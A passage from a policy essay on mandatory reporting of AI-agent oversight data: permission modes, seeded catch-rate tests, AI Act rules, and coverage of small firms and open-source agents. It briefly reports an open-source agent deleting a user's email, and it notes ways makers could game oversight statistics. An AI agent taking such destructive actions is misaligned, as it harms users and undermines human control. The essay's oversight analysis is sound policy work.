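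Makers could still manipulate the form. In the example, testing only early in a session would raise the reported catch rate from 31% to 40%, which is why the form separates early and late results. A maker could also label a very permissive reviewing model as automated review, which would move users out of the "no check" column. To prevent this, the laboratory should test every maker's automated reviewer on the same dangerous commands and publish the share each reviewer blocks.

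### Whether to make reporting compulsory

Anthropic argues that it is too early to require particular forms of interaction, such as human approval of every action. It says these rules would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that regulators should ask whether people can effectively monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic benefits commercially when its agents stop less often, but the evidence supports much of its argument. Testers in its experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so a law requiring more approval prompts could easily lead people to approve more commands carelessly.

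Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can intervene in a high-risk system and stop it, but generally not that they approve each step. It makes an exception for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a list of suspects. In most cases, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Approval rules are easier to justify there because a single wrong match can lead to an arrest. The same reasoning could support required approval for an agent's rare, irreversible actions, though a regulator should test whether the approvers catch mistakes.

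The reporting form doesn't prescribe how users supervise their agents, so Anthropic's objection doesn't apply to a duty to report. Anthropic also calls for better monitoring after release, and its own standard of "effectively monitor and intervene" requires evidence, which a seeded test could supply. A company that wants to choose its own method of oversight should be willing to show that it works.

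The main argument for mandatory disclosure is that companies can otherwise stop publishing when the results become embarrassing. Chan and colleagues expect companies to share strong results on AI evaluations but warn that they could omit weak ones. The same incentive applies to data on permissions. Anthropic's figures on allow-rules supported its case for automated review. If users later switched from automated review to bypass mode, the company would have much less reason to publish that trend.

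However, Anthropic has released unflattering figures without being legally required to, and a badly designed law could leave companies knowing less. If companies had to report only the data they already held, their safest course would be to stop collecting it. The law would therefore have to require measurement as well as reporting, and protecting companies from fines for honest results would remove one reason to resist it. Without such a requirement, companies will probably keep publishing isolated figures that can't show a trend. The most reasonable place to start is compulsory but confidential reporting by the largest developers, with audits.

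Incident reports would complement these figures but can't replace them. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) says that the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents aims to detect risks early, but a report arrives only after something has gone wrong. Each report would be more useful if it included the user's permission settings, because analysts could compare them with the figures for all users.

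### Small firms and open-source agents

The full form would be expensive for a small maker to complete and would reveal little. A maker that could plant only 60 dangerous prompts a quarter would have a margin of error of up to 13 percentage points either way. The AI Act already lets small companies meet some of its quality-management requirements in a simplified way. A reporting law could similarly require makers with fewer than, say, 100,000 active users to list only default settings and changes.

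The number of users alone is a poor guide to danger, though. An agent with 2,000 users that can move money from company accounts may need closer attention than one with a million users that edits documents. Regulators could lower the user threshold for agents that can make payments, send messages outside the company or change live systems.

Open-source agents are harder to cover because there may be no company that receives usage data. Anyone can download and change OpenClaw, for example, the open-source agent that deleted Summer Yue's email. The AI Act largely exempts free, open-source systems unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to its transparency rules. A law requiring open-source developers to collect telemetry would also be easy to evade, since a user could delete the code that sends it.

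This gap can make the reported figures improve even when nothing has become safer. Suppose 25,000 of a product's 100,000 users choose bypass mode, and 10,000 of them move to an open-source agent and run it the same way. The product's bypass rate falls from 25% to about 17%.

Regulators could estimate some of the missing use from other sources. Model providers can see which tools an open-source agent offers their models, but not whether a person approved each action. Public download counts show which agents are spreading. Regulators could also survey a random sample of employers each year about which agents their staff use, what permissions those agents have, and whether anyone has tested how well people supervise them. The survey would also cover agents whose models run entirely on the employer's own computers, if the employer knows about them.
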